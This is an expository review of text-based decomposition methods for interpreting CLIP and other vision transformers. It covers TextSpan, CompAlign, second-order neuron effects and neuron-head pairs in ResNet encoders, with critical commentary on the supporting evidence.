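# Influence and critiques of Yossi Gandelsman's text-based decomposition of vision transformers

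## How the 2023 method splits CLIP's image representation and labels the parts

Text-based decomposition is a method that finds what each internal part of an image-recognition network adds to its output and describes it in words. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, developed it at UC Berkeley for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. They split the vector that CLIP computes for an image into a sum of vectors, each from one component of the network and one position in the image. Their algorithm, TextSpan, then picks sentences that describe what a component contributes.

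The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hope it will help explain safety problems in current models and anticipate them in future ones.

### CLIP and the vision transformer

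*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text, collected from the internet. CLIP has two networks, called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, then multiplies it by a matrix to place it in a joint embedding space shared by images and text. The encoders are trained together on batches of N images and their N captions. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N correct image-caption pairs and lowers it for the N² − N incorrect ones.

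A model trained in this way can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The accuracy figures below are for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, unless another dataset is named.

Gandelsman and colleagues studied the versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), the architecture that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state serves as the network's output. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information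 between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes every token separately.

An attention block has several attention heads that run in parallel. To update the class token, a head computes a weight for every token (the weights sum to one), multiplies each token by the head's own matrix, and adds up the weighted results. Each block then adds its output to a running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. They also showed, for language models, that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add up; the 2023 method relies on little beyond these properties.

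### The image vector as a sum

The class token starts as a fixed learned vector, z₀. The attention block of layer 1 adds a vector to it, the MLP block of layer 1 adds another, and so on to the last layer. A matrix P then maps the result into the joint embedding space. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so P can act on each term separately:

image vector = P·z₀ + Σₗ P·(attention output of layer l) + Σₗ P·(MLP output of layer l)

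Each attention output is itself a sum over heads h and tokens i. Write α(i,l,h) for the weight that head h in layer l gives to token i, W(l,h) for the head's matrix, and z(i,l−1) for the token as it enters the layer. One term of the sum is then

c(i,l,h) = P · α(i,l,h) · W(l,h) · z(i,l−1)

In ViT-L, the model that Gandelsman and colleagues examined most closely, the attention blocks alone produce 98,688 terms per image. The model has 24 layers of 16 heads, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, split into patches of 14 by 14, gives 256 patches plus the class token, so the total is 24 × 16 × 257.

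Each term lies in the joint embedding space, which makes it interpretable. CLIP scores an image against a sentence by the inner product of their vectors, divided by the vectors' lengths. Inner products distribute over sums, so the inner product of c(i,l,h) with the vector for "a photo of a dog" is the part of the dog score that comes from that head at that position. Adding the terms over all positions gives a head's contribution, and adding them over all layers and heads gives the contribution of a position in the image.

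In practice, CLIP models rescale the class token before applying P, by an amount that depends on the image. This step is layer normalisation. Gandelsman and colleagues record the scale while the model runs, fold it into P, and spread the leftover constant evenly over the terms, so the sum stays exact for that image. The term c(i,l,h) belongs to position i, but some of its content may come from elsewhere in the image, because earlier attention blocks mix information from other patches into a token before it reaches a late layer.

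### Which components matter

Labelling every component would take a lot of work, so Gandelsman and colleagues first checked which ones have a noticeable direct effect, meaning an effect through their own term in the sum and not through later layers. They used mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images and so removes whatever varies between images. They then measured how far zero-shot accuracy fell.

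Averaging out the direct contributions of every MLP block reduced accuracy only slightly, from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L, from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smaller ViT-B, and from 77.95% to 76.30% in the larger ViT-H. Averaging out all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but averaging out those four as well cut accuracy drastically. That leaves 64 of ViT-L's 384 heads to label.

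The ablation alters only the early layers' and MLP blocks' own terms in the final sum. It leaves their input to later layers in place, so they may still affect the representation indirectly.

### TextSpan

A head's contribution in ViT-L is a vector of 768 numbers that changes from image to image. TextSpan looks for a short list of sentences whose directions account for most of that change. The aim resembles principal component analysis, the standard technique for finding the directions along which data vary most, with the restriction that every direction must be the CLIP vector of some sentence in a fixed candidate pool. No formula gives the best list under that restriction, so the algorithm proceeds greedily, one sentence at a time:

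1. Run K images through the model and stack the head's K output vectors as the rows of a matrix C.
2. Encode the M candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder and project the resulting vectors onto the space that the rows of C span. These are the rows of a second matrix, R.
3. Take the inner product of every candidate with every head output, and choose the candidate whose inner products have the largest variance across the images.
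4. Remove the chosen direction, by projection, from all head outputs and from all remaining candidates.
5. Return to step 3 until the list has the desired length m.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) places TextSpan in the matching-pursuit family of older signal-processing algorithms, which approximate a signal by a weighted sum of a few entries from a fixed dictionary.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the steps. Suppose four images give the head outputs (2,0), (−2,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Their average is zero, and their total variance is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The pool has three candidates.

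| Candidate | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after removing "red" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 2.00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "striped" | (0, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| "red stripes" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |

In round 1, TextSpan selects "red", which explains 2.0 of the 2.5. Removing that direction turns the first two outputs into (0,0) and leaves the other two unchanged. In round 2, TextSpan selects "striped", which explains the remaining 0.5.

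"Red stripes" did well in round 1 but is never selected. After the projection, its vector points in exactly the same direction as the one for "striped" but is shorter, and TextSpan does not rescale candidates before comparing them. A sentence that overlaps with an earlier choice therefore starts the next round at a disadvantage. Variance also ignores sign, so the image with output (−2,0) counts as much in favour of "red" as the image with output (2,0), although the head moves the first image's representation away from "red". TextSpan therefore returns a set of axes, and an image can lie at either end of each one.

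Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to generate the pool of 3,498 candidate sentences. They first asked for short, general descriptions of images, then looked at the results and asked for more sentences of the kinds that had turned up, such as colours and letters. This second round added more candidates in the areas where the heads had already looked interpretable, which probably makes some of the lists look cleaner.

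### What the labels look like

Many of the lists centre on one property. The top descriptions for head 11 of layer 22 include "A charcoal gray color" and "Sepia-toned photograph", and Gandelsman and colleagues named it a colour head. They labelled head 11 of layer 21 geolocation because its list includes "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Cyprus". Other heads drew lists of shapes, animals, seasons or letters of the alphabet. The list for the counting head, head 10 of layer 23, however, mixes the number of things in a picture with numerals that appear in it, since it includes both "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 10".

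TextSpan produces only the descriptions. People choose the one-word names by interpreting them, and *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) notes that the algorithm does not assign an explicit concept to a head.

Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels by eye. They retrieved the images whose head output best matched a description, and the images fitted that description. They also used single heads to find images similar to a starting picture. For the same picture, the colour head returned other pictures with black-and-white objects, while the counting head returned pictures with two objects. Finally, they measured how much each image patch contributed to a head's output along a labelled direction. In a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the patches showing the tower contributed most to a geolocation head's direction for "Photo taken in Paris, France".

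To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and his colleagues replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto that head's chosen descriptions, replaced everything else with its average, and measured ImageNet accuracy again. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. At every list length from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than random vectors or the same number of common English words. A pool of 28,767 sentences written for the individual ImageNet classes did better with short lists, but the two sets of sentences were about equal at 60 descriptions. The score measures how much useful signal survives when a head's 768-dimensional output is reduced to 60 dimensions, not whether the sentences describe that output correctly.

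Grouping the terms by position gives a heatmap of the regions that raise the score for a sentence, and applying a threshold to the heatmap gives an outline of the object. On 4,276 ImageNet images, the outlines had a mean overlap (intersection over union) of 54.5% with hand-drawn ones, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier explanation method in the comparison.

### The Waterbirds test

If a head carries information about location, removing it should make CLIP less dependent on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut from photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear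 on the matching background, so a model can do well on average by recognising the scenery. The test images split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Relying on the scenery lowers worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classifies worst.

Even without training on Waterbirds, CLIP's intact ViT-L classified 94.8% of landbirds on land correctly but only 47.7% of landbirds on water. Gandelsman and colleagues used the TextSpan lists to select by hand every head that seemed to deal with geolocation or the type of place shown, then mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

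| Model | Worst group, intact | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The ViT-L result, highlighted in the paper's introduction, is impressive for an intervention that involves no training. But the best random removal already gained ten points, so the labels account for only the remaining fifteen or so.

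In ViT-H, the ablation weakened the influence of the background, although worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%. The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds shrank from 25.4 points to 10.1 for landbirds and from 32.6 to 19.0 for waterbirds. But removing background information did not correct the model's general lean towards "landbird". ViT-H was already poor at recognising waterbirds, even on water (69.8%), and removing the location heads lowered that accuracy to 62.3%.

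Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain for ViT-L, and lower accuracy on another dataset, when they reran the procedure as a baseline in *Debiasing CLIP*. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 61.8% for ViT-L and from 50.3% to 58.7% for ViT-H. The intact models score differently from those of 2023, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Their own method finds the heads automatically, by comparing images that the model gets wrong with images that it gets right, and also strengthens the heads that carry information about the birds. It reached 74.6% for ViT-L and 71.3% for ViT-H. On CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs sorted by background, removing the heads picked out with TextSpan lowered accuracy on the hard images for all three model sizes, including a drop from 66.1% to 62.5% for ViT-L.

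### The claim and its stated limits

Gandelsman and colleagues concluded that a "scalable understanding of transformer models is attainable" and that people can use it to repair models. The decomposition and TextSpan run automatically, but the repair depended on a person reading 64 lists and deciding what each was about. Yeo and colleagues object that this step takes extensive effort and is often inconclusive.

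Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, they studied only direct effects, which exclude whatever a component does through later layers. This leaves out nearly everything the MLP blocks do, and the same three researchers addressed this gap in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). Second, they left other image encoders, such as the older ResNet design, to future work, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) has since studied ResNet encoders.

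The other limit is that many heads have no clear role. The list for head 10 of layer 20 contains "A bowl", "A laptop" and "Reflective ocean view", and the list for head 3 of the same layer mentions Spain, a preschool teacher and a breeze. Gandelsman and colleagues suggested that such heads may correspond to no coherent property, that the pool may lack the right sentence, or that several heads may have a role only in combination. A larger pool could test whether a sentence was missing, but it would not help with heads that make sense only as a group, because TextSpan examines each head on its own.

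## Extending the method to vision transformers that have no text encoder

TextSpan can compare a head's output with sentences only because CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, which most vision transformers do not. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained to classify ImageNet images, and DINO and DINOv2 were trained on images without labels or captions. Their heads also add vectors to the output, but those vectors cannot be compared directly with a sentence.

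Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) proposed a two-part solution in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. RepDecompose splits a model's final image vector into contributions from the model's components. CompAlign then maps each contribution into CLIP's space, where CLIP's text encoder can supply the labels.

### RepDecompose

The 2023 formula fits a plain vision transformer that outputs its class token. It would need a separate derivation for Swin, which computes attention inside small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages; for MaxViT, which mixes two other kinds of attention with convolutional blocks; and for models that output the average of all tokens.

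RepDecompose automates the derivation by working backwards from the final vector through the computation graph, the record of every operation that produced that vector. When the model adds two vectors, RepDecompose follows both, and when the model multiplies by a matrix, it applies the matrix to each term separately. When the model joins the outputs of several heads end to end, it rewrites the long vector as a sum in which each term contains one head's output and zeros elsewhere. It treats constants and layer normalisation as Gandelsman and colleagues did, and stops at any nonlinear operation. The resulting terms add up to the final vector.

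Balasubramanian and colleagues' algorithm also cuts the computational graph at the input of each component, so it returns only direct effects, as Gandelsman's 2023 method does. They split the models into attention heads and MLP blocks but left convolutional blocks whole.

To decide how many layers to analyse, they mean-ablated each model layer by layer, starting from the last. ImageNet accuracy soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after they had ablated more than half of the layers, which suggests that these models store useful information redundantly across layers. One of the four, DINO, was trained without labels, so classification training alone does not explain the difference. The later analysis covers 65 late components in each of DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, 134 in Swin and 156 in MaxViT, and combines everything earlier into one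 term.

### CompAlign

Moayeri and colleagues had already learned a linear map from a model's whole final vector into CLIP's space, a method they called Text-to-Concept. CompAlign learns a separate linear map fᵢ for each component i. It needs images but no labels: the studied model and CLIP process the same image, and training adjusts the maps so that the translated contributions cᵢ add up to a vector pointing the same way as CLIP's vector, z. The loss is

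average over images of [1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first part is the cosine distance between the translated sum and CLIP's vector. The second part penalises any map that is not orthogonal. An orthogonal map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The constant λ, set to 1/768, controls the strength of the penalty.

The penalty exists because TextSpan ranks sentences by variance. Suppose a head's output has variance 4 along the direction for shape and 1 along the direction for texture. A map that triples lengths along the texture direction and leaves the shape direction unchanged would raise the texture variance to 9. TextSpan would then rank texture first, even though the original head varies mostly with shape.

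To rule this out, Balasubramanian and colleagues require that if a vector u is no longer than a vector v, then u is still no longer than v after translation, whether one map translates both or two different maps do. They prove that only scaled rotations and reflections meet this requirement:

1. If u and v have equal length, the requirement applies in both directions, so their translations have equal length too.
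2. Every vector is a multiple of a unit vector, so a map must multiply all lengths by one constant, c.
3. Applying the requirement to the same vector under two different maps shows that all the maps share the same c.
4. Lengths determine inner products, because uᵀv = ¼(‖u+v‖² − ‖u−v‖²). Each map therefore multiplies every inner product by c², which means that fᵢᵀfᵢ = c²I.

The published proof has a plus sign where the formula in step 4 should have a minus, but the conclusion holds. The penalty fixes c at 1 without affecting cosine distance, which does not depend on overall length.

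The theorem ensures that features keep their sizes, but not that they get the right labels. A rotation could map a model's shape direction onto CLIP's texture direction without changing any length. Only the cosine term discourages this, by requiring the translated sum to match CLIP's vector on many images. The penalty discourages distortion but does not prevent it, and no linear map can preserve every length when the target space has fewer dimensions than the source.

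*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) gives some support for using rotations. It reports that a length-preserving map from one CLIP model's 512-dimensional space into another's 768-dimensional space keeps image-text matching accurate. Both models learned from captions, however, so the result may not carry over to DINO.

### How well the labels survive translation

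DeiT allows a direct check because its ImageNet classifier contains one vector in DeiT's own space for each of 1,000 classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on DeiT's components with these vectors as the candidate pool, which gave ten reference labels per component without using CLIP. They then translated the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan with CLIP's vectors for the same class names, and counted exact matches with the reference labels.

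| Method | Average share of exact matches | Cosine distance to CLIP's image vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map shared by all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

With CompAlign, fewer than two of the ten labels match on average. Two random ten-class lists would share about 1% of their entries, so the translation preserves some information. Exact matching is a strict test because it gives no credit for near matches. TextSpan's greedy procedure makes it stricter, since a different early choice changes what remains for the later rounds.

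The paper prints lists for only one component, and a reader could guess its theme from the CompAlign list but could not rely on any single label. DeiT's own classifier gives mostly indoor items, including "wardrobe", "library", "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen". The CompAlign list contains the last three of these, plus "filing cabinet" and "bookstore", which are close to other entries in DeiT's list. But it also contains "snorkel", "red wolf", "Norwich Terrier" and "gyromitra", a mushroom.

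Most of the improvement comes from giving each component its own map. The penalty adds only 0.03, and Balasubramanian and colleagues report no error bars. They report the check only for DeiT. DINO and DINOv2 have no built-in classifier to supply reference labels.

### A score instead of one label per head

Balasubramanian and colleagues found evidence for the 2023 suggestion that some heads have a role only in combination with others. Many components encode the same feature, especially in the ImageNet-trained models. In Swin and MaxViT, single components respond weakly to every feature tested, but groups of them encode the features well.

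They therefore replaced the single label with a score for every pair of component and feature. A user describes a feature by examples, so "pattern" might be described by "spotted pattern", "striped pattern" and "checkered pattern". CLIP's text encoder turns the examples into vectors, which the algorithm converts into perpendicular directions. Along each direction, the algorithm measures the correlation across images between the component's translated contribution and the whole translated representation. The score is the average of these correlations. Ranking components by score shows which ones matter most for a feature such as "location", and a user can add up the contributions of the top few.

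The eight features tested were colour, texture, animal, person, location, pattern, shape and fabric. Balasubramanian and colleagues say they chose the features and their examples arbitrarily.

They used the score to repeat the Waterbirds test of reliance on backgrounds, after rebuilding the dataset to exclude background photographs that already contained birds. For each model, they picked the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds, and mean-ablated them.

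| Model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average of groups, before | Average of groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 50.7% | 74.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models, though DINOv2 had little room to improve. The removal usually lowered accuracy where bird and background matched. DINO's accuracy on waterbirds over water, for example, fell from 98.5% to 94.4%.

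The test has no random-removal control. In 2023, random removals improved ViT-L by up to ten points, more than DeiT gained here. The gains are consistent with the score identifying location components, but they don't show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right ones.

### Whether the concepts belong to the model or to CLIP

CompAlign trains its maps to reproduce CLIP's vector, and every candidate label is also a CLIP vector. The labels may therefore reflect CLIP's concepts more than those of the studied model. If DINO encodes a property that CLIP does not, no candidate label will match it, and TextSpan will return the nearest CLIP concept.

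The main numerical check on the score has the same weakness. For each component and phrase, Balasubramanian and colleagues measured how closely the translated component's similarity to the phrase tracked that of CLIP's image vector. They used the resulting ranking as a stand-in for ground truth. The score's ranking of components agreed with it fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.684 for DeiT to 0.849 for MaxViT (1 would be perfect agreement). But both rankings use the same learned maps and CLIP's text vectors. They differ mainly in whether they compare a component with CLIP's image vector or with the translated sum, which training has pushed towards that vector, so some agreement is built into the check.

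Balasubramanian and colleagues also trained the maps on ImageNet's validation images, then computed the scores and retrieved images from the same set, so those results don't measure how well the maps work on new images. For Waterbirds they used different images, but they used the maps only to choose which components to remove.

Balasubramanian and colleagues answer part of the objection with an image retrieval experiment. They used the scores to select components for a feature, then summed their untranslated outputs and looked for images with similar sums. For a leopard-print handbag, one model's "pattern" components returned leopards, while its "fabric" components returned other bags of similar glossy material. They conclude that "this specialization is not a result of the CLIP alignment procedure".

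This is good evidence that the components differ in what they respond to, since the final comparison does not use CLIP. It is weaker evidence that the names given to the components are accurate, because the researchers chose the components using CLIP-based scores and tuned the number of components separately for each image, and the results are examples judged by eye. The experiment also cannot reveal specialisations that CLIP cannot match to a text description.

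Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give a more general reason to distrust learned maps. They studied model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe CompAlign as related to this method. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain patches of colour into one trained to recognise grey handwritten digits. The combined network classified the colour patches with 100% accuracy, although they contained no digits. Clustered random noise also worked in place of the first network.

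A successful map therefore does not prove that two models represent the same information. The result doesn't transfer directly to CompAlign, because Smith and colleagues trained their connecting layer on class labels and did not restrict it to rotations. But it does make CompAlign's low cosine distance poor evidence that the individual labels are right. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the criticism and argues that the problem arises because standard stitching ignores which image changes leave each model's representation unchanged.

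How much this matters depends on how far the studied model's concepts differ from those of a model trained on captions. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2 with a supervised vision transformer and with SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from image-text pairs. They trained a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary shared across all three models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

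Many entries were active in all three models, and the entries that mattered most for reconstructing the models' vectors tended to be shared. Others were active only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the top faces of boxes. On average, an entry active in DINOv2 was also active in both other models 26.6% of the time, compared with 34.4% for entries active in SigLIP and 32.6% for those active in the supervised model. Borrowed labels are therefore likely to describe much of what DINOv2 represents but miss some of the geometric features it represents.

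In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found DINOv2 features that would be hard to name with an ordinary caption. Their dictionary of 32,000 entries includes "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object and help with classification. They also suggest that DINOv2's concepts may be bounded regions of the space rather than single directions. If so, a better translation into CLIP's space would not be enough, because TextSpan can only return directions.

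### Later ways of connecting images and words

*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) has since trained a text encoder from scratch for a frozen DINOv2, and *DINOv3* (2025) did the same for DINOv2's successor. Both add two trainable transformer blocks between the image model and the shared space. A decomposition could follow each original head's direct term past these blocks, but the blocks would add their own terms, learned from captions. The new text encoders therefore do not give direct access to the frozen models' concepts either.

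*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses a single map, as Text-to-Concept did, to explain a classifier's whole representation. Other methods use no map. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels neurons in several vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, an algorithm that finds the word whose CLIP scores best match the images that activate a neuron. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses a CLIP-type model to label neurons from the images that activate them most. Neither approach can distort a component through a badly learned map, but both rely on CLIP or a similar model to identify what the images have in common.

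*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) gives the studied model more influence over the result. A language model proposes concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP estimates a map of where each one appears in the images. The method keeps these maps fixed and learns a vector for each concept so that together they reconstruct the classifier's activations. It then adds and removes concepts to test whether they affect the classifier's decision, which a match with CLIP cannot show. On an ImageNet classifier, it scored 0.973 for restoring predictions by adding its top concepts, against 0.952 for the best method without names. For disrupting predictions by removing them, it scored 0.902, against 0.939. However, the main experiments used convolutional networks, and the vocabulary still depends on what the language model proposes and what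 CLIP can locate.

For DINO, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces CLIP's text vector for a class name with either the average of DINO's own vectors for images of that class or a sum of class-related features from a transcoder. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP block using features that are easier to interpret. Both replacements keep the analysis in DINO's own space, but the method needs example images of every concept and cannot find unanticipated concepts by searching a list of sentences.

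## From attention heads to neurons and to models that generate text

The 2023 method labels attention heads but leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. Gandelsman and colleagues studied the individual neurons that make up these blocks in a follow-up released in June 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. For each token, a neuron computes a number called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the token.

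### Why direct effects and ablation miss a neuron's role

A neuron's direct effect is its activation on the class token, times its fixed vector, times the matrix P. In CLIP these effects are close to constant, so they reveal almost nothing about what a neuron responds to.

The usual alternative is to replace a neuron's activation with its average and then run the rest of the network. The resulting change in the output is the neuron's indirect effect, which includes its influence through every later layer. But many neurons encode the same concept, and later layers often compensate for a missing part (self-repair), so the output may hardly change even if the neuron normally contributes a lot.

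### The second-order effect

Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured only the paths that run from a neuron through a later attention head and then straight to the output. They call the sum of these paths the second-order effect. It follows from the 2023 formula in three steps:

1. On token i, neuron n of layer l has activation p(i,n) and adds p(i,n)·w(n) to the residual stream, where w(n) is the neuron's fixed vector.
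2. A head h in a later layer l′ multiplies each token by the attention weight α(i,l′,h) and by its matrix W(l′,h). The token now contains the neuron's addition, so the head's output contains α(i,l′,h)·p(i,n)·W(l′,h)·w(n).
3. The matrix P maps this into the joint embedding space. Adding up all tokens, heads and later layers gives the second-order effect:

φ(n) = Σ over l′ > l, h and i of [p(i,n)·α(i,l′,h)] · [P·W(l′,h)·w(n)]

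The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector fixed for each head. If a neuron has activation 3 on one patch and 0 elsewhere, and a later head gives that patch a weight of 0.2, the neuron adds 0.6 times that head's fixed vector to the image representation.

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed. A neuron can also change which tokens later heads attend to and how strongly later neurons activate. Gandelsman and colleagues left both effects to future work.

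The researchers compared the two measurements on layer 9 of ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with 12 layers. Averaging out the activations of all the layer's neurons left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%. Averaging out only their second-order effects left it at 29.6%, and the researchers attribute the difference to self-repair. The second-order effect measures what a neuron contributes in normal operation, while the 52.3% measures how well the model performs without the layer's neurons, so the lower figure does not mean that the model depends on them more than ablation suggests.

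### What single neurons contribute

In ViT-B/32, the second-order effects matter most in layers 8 to 10, just before the heads with the largest direct effects. In ViT-L, these second-order effects are weaker and spread over more layers.

Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out every neuron's effect except on the images where it was largest, but it dropped significantly when they averaged out the effect only on the 100 images where it was largest.

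They also found that a neuron's effect lies close to a single direction, r, in the joint embedding space. Replacing each effect with a multiple of r plus a constant made almost no difference to ImageNet classification accuracy. However, in layer 9 this direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in the effects (11.0% for indirect effects), and the rest gets no label.

The researchers used orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from the same family as TextSpan, to describe r in words. They drew candidates from either the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. Accuracy approached the original when each neuron had 128 entries.

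The descriptions show that the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The top words for neuron 2914 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects show both cars and boats. Other lists are harder to interpret, such as the one for neuron 2002, whose strongest words are "genres" (with a negative weight), "governance", "gravel" and "conserve". These are only the top four of 128 entries, so a complete description of one neuron is much longer than a short label.

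### Fooling CLIP with the descriptions

If one neuron stands for both dogs and elephants, adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might push CLIP towards "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to test the descriptions. For a pair of classes, they picked the 100 neurons whose directions best separated the two and collected the 25 words with the most weight in those neurons' descriptions. A language model wrote captions that combined these words with the true class and left out the wrong one. An image generator then produced 100 pictures, and the researchers removed any that showed the wrong object or lacked the right one.

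They ran the test three times for each pair. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 100, that CLIP assigned to the wrong class.

| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Words most similar to the class difference | Indirect effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
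| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

The second-order descriptions did better than the alternatives on every pair, including words chosen without looking at any neuron. This is better evidence than matching labels to images by eye, because the descriptions predicted mistakes on new pictures. But dog and deer is an outlier. On the other four pairs the attack failed more than 90% of the time, and for bird and frog the lead of three pictures is smaller than the standard deviation across runs (4.5). A low success rate does not by itself show that the descriptions are wrong, since the caption writer or the image generator may drop important words, and other neurons may cancel the effect.

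The neurons also gave slightly better object outlines than the 2023 head-based heatmaps, with an average overlap of 59.0% compared with 58.1% on the same model.

### Pairs of neurons and heads in ResNet encoders

CLIP also comes with ResNet image encoders, which use convolutions. Each ResNet block adds its output to a running sum and then sets negative values in the result to zero, which prevents a clean split into contributions from each block. A clean split is possible only at the last step, where an attention layer combines the final block's neuron activations into the image vector.

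In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), Edmund Bu and Yossi Gandelsman split this step into neuron-head pairs. A pair's contribution is what one neuron of the final block adds to the output through one attention head. They argue that heads are too coarse because CLIP learns many more concepts than it has heads, so each head must encode several. They argue that whole neurons are also too coarse because a neuron's total contribution mixes its paths through all the heads, which act independently.

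They tested this by replacing every contribution with its best approximation along a single direction. The intact model, RN50x16, classifies 70.7% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy stayed at 70.7% with one direction per pair, but fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron and to 70.0% with four per neuron.

The pairs must score perfectly because a single direction is enough to describe each one. In this layer, a pair's contribution is always one fixed vector scaled by a number that depends on the image. The neuron result is more informative because it shows that a neuron's paths through different heads point in usefully different directions. The pairs also concentrate the signal better. Keeping the most important 20% of them and averaging out the rest lowered accuracy by only about five points.

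Bu and Gandelsman report that pairs remain polysemantic, meaning that a single direction can carry several meanings, although some appear less so. The text labels also do not always capture what makes a pair distinctive. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its pairing with head 21 responds most to butterflies on clothing. But the pair's description is "butterfly", "roses" and "grizzlies", and its direction is much closer to the text vector for "butterfly" than to the one for "butterfly clothing". The researchers noticed the narrower meaning in the images to which the pair contributes most. To look for similar cases in other neurons, they had ChatGPT compare the top images of pairs and neurons, then checked some of the results by hand.

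They also used the pairs to outline objects in PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with many classes. The average overlap was 26.2% when they used the 20,000 pairs most similar to each class name, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method on the same encoder. With 100 pairs, it fell to 20.0%, so the few pairs whose directions best match a class name do not capture the class on their own.

### Learned features for heads that respond to writing

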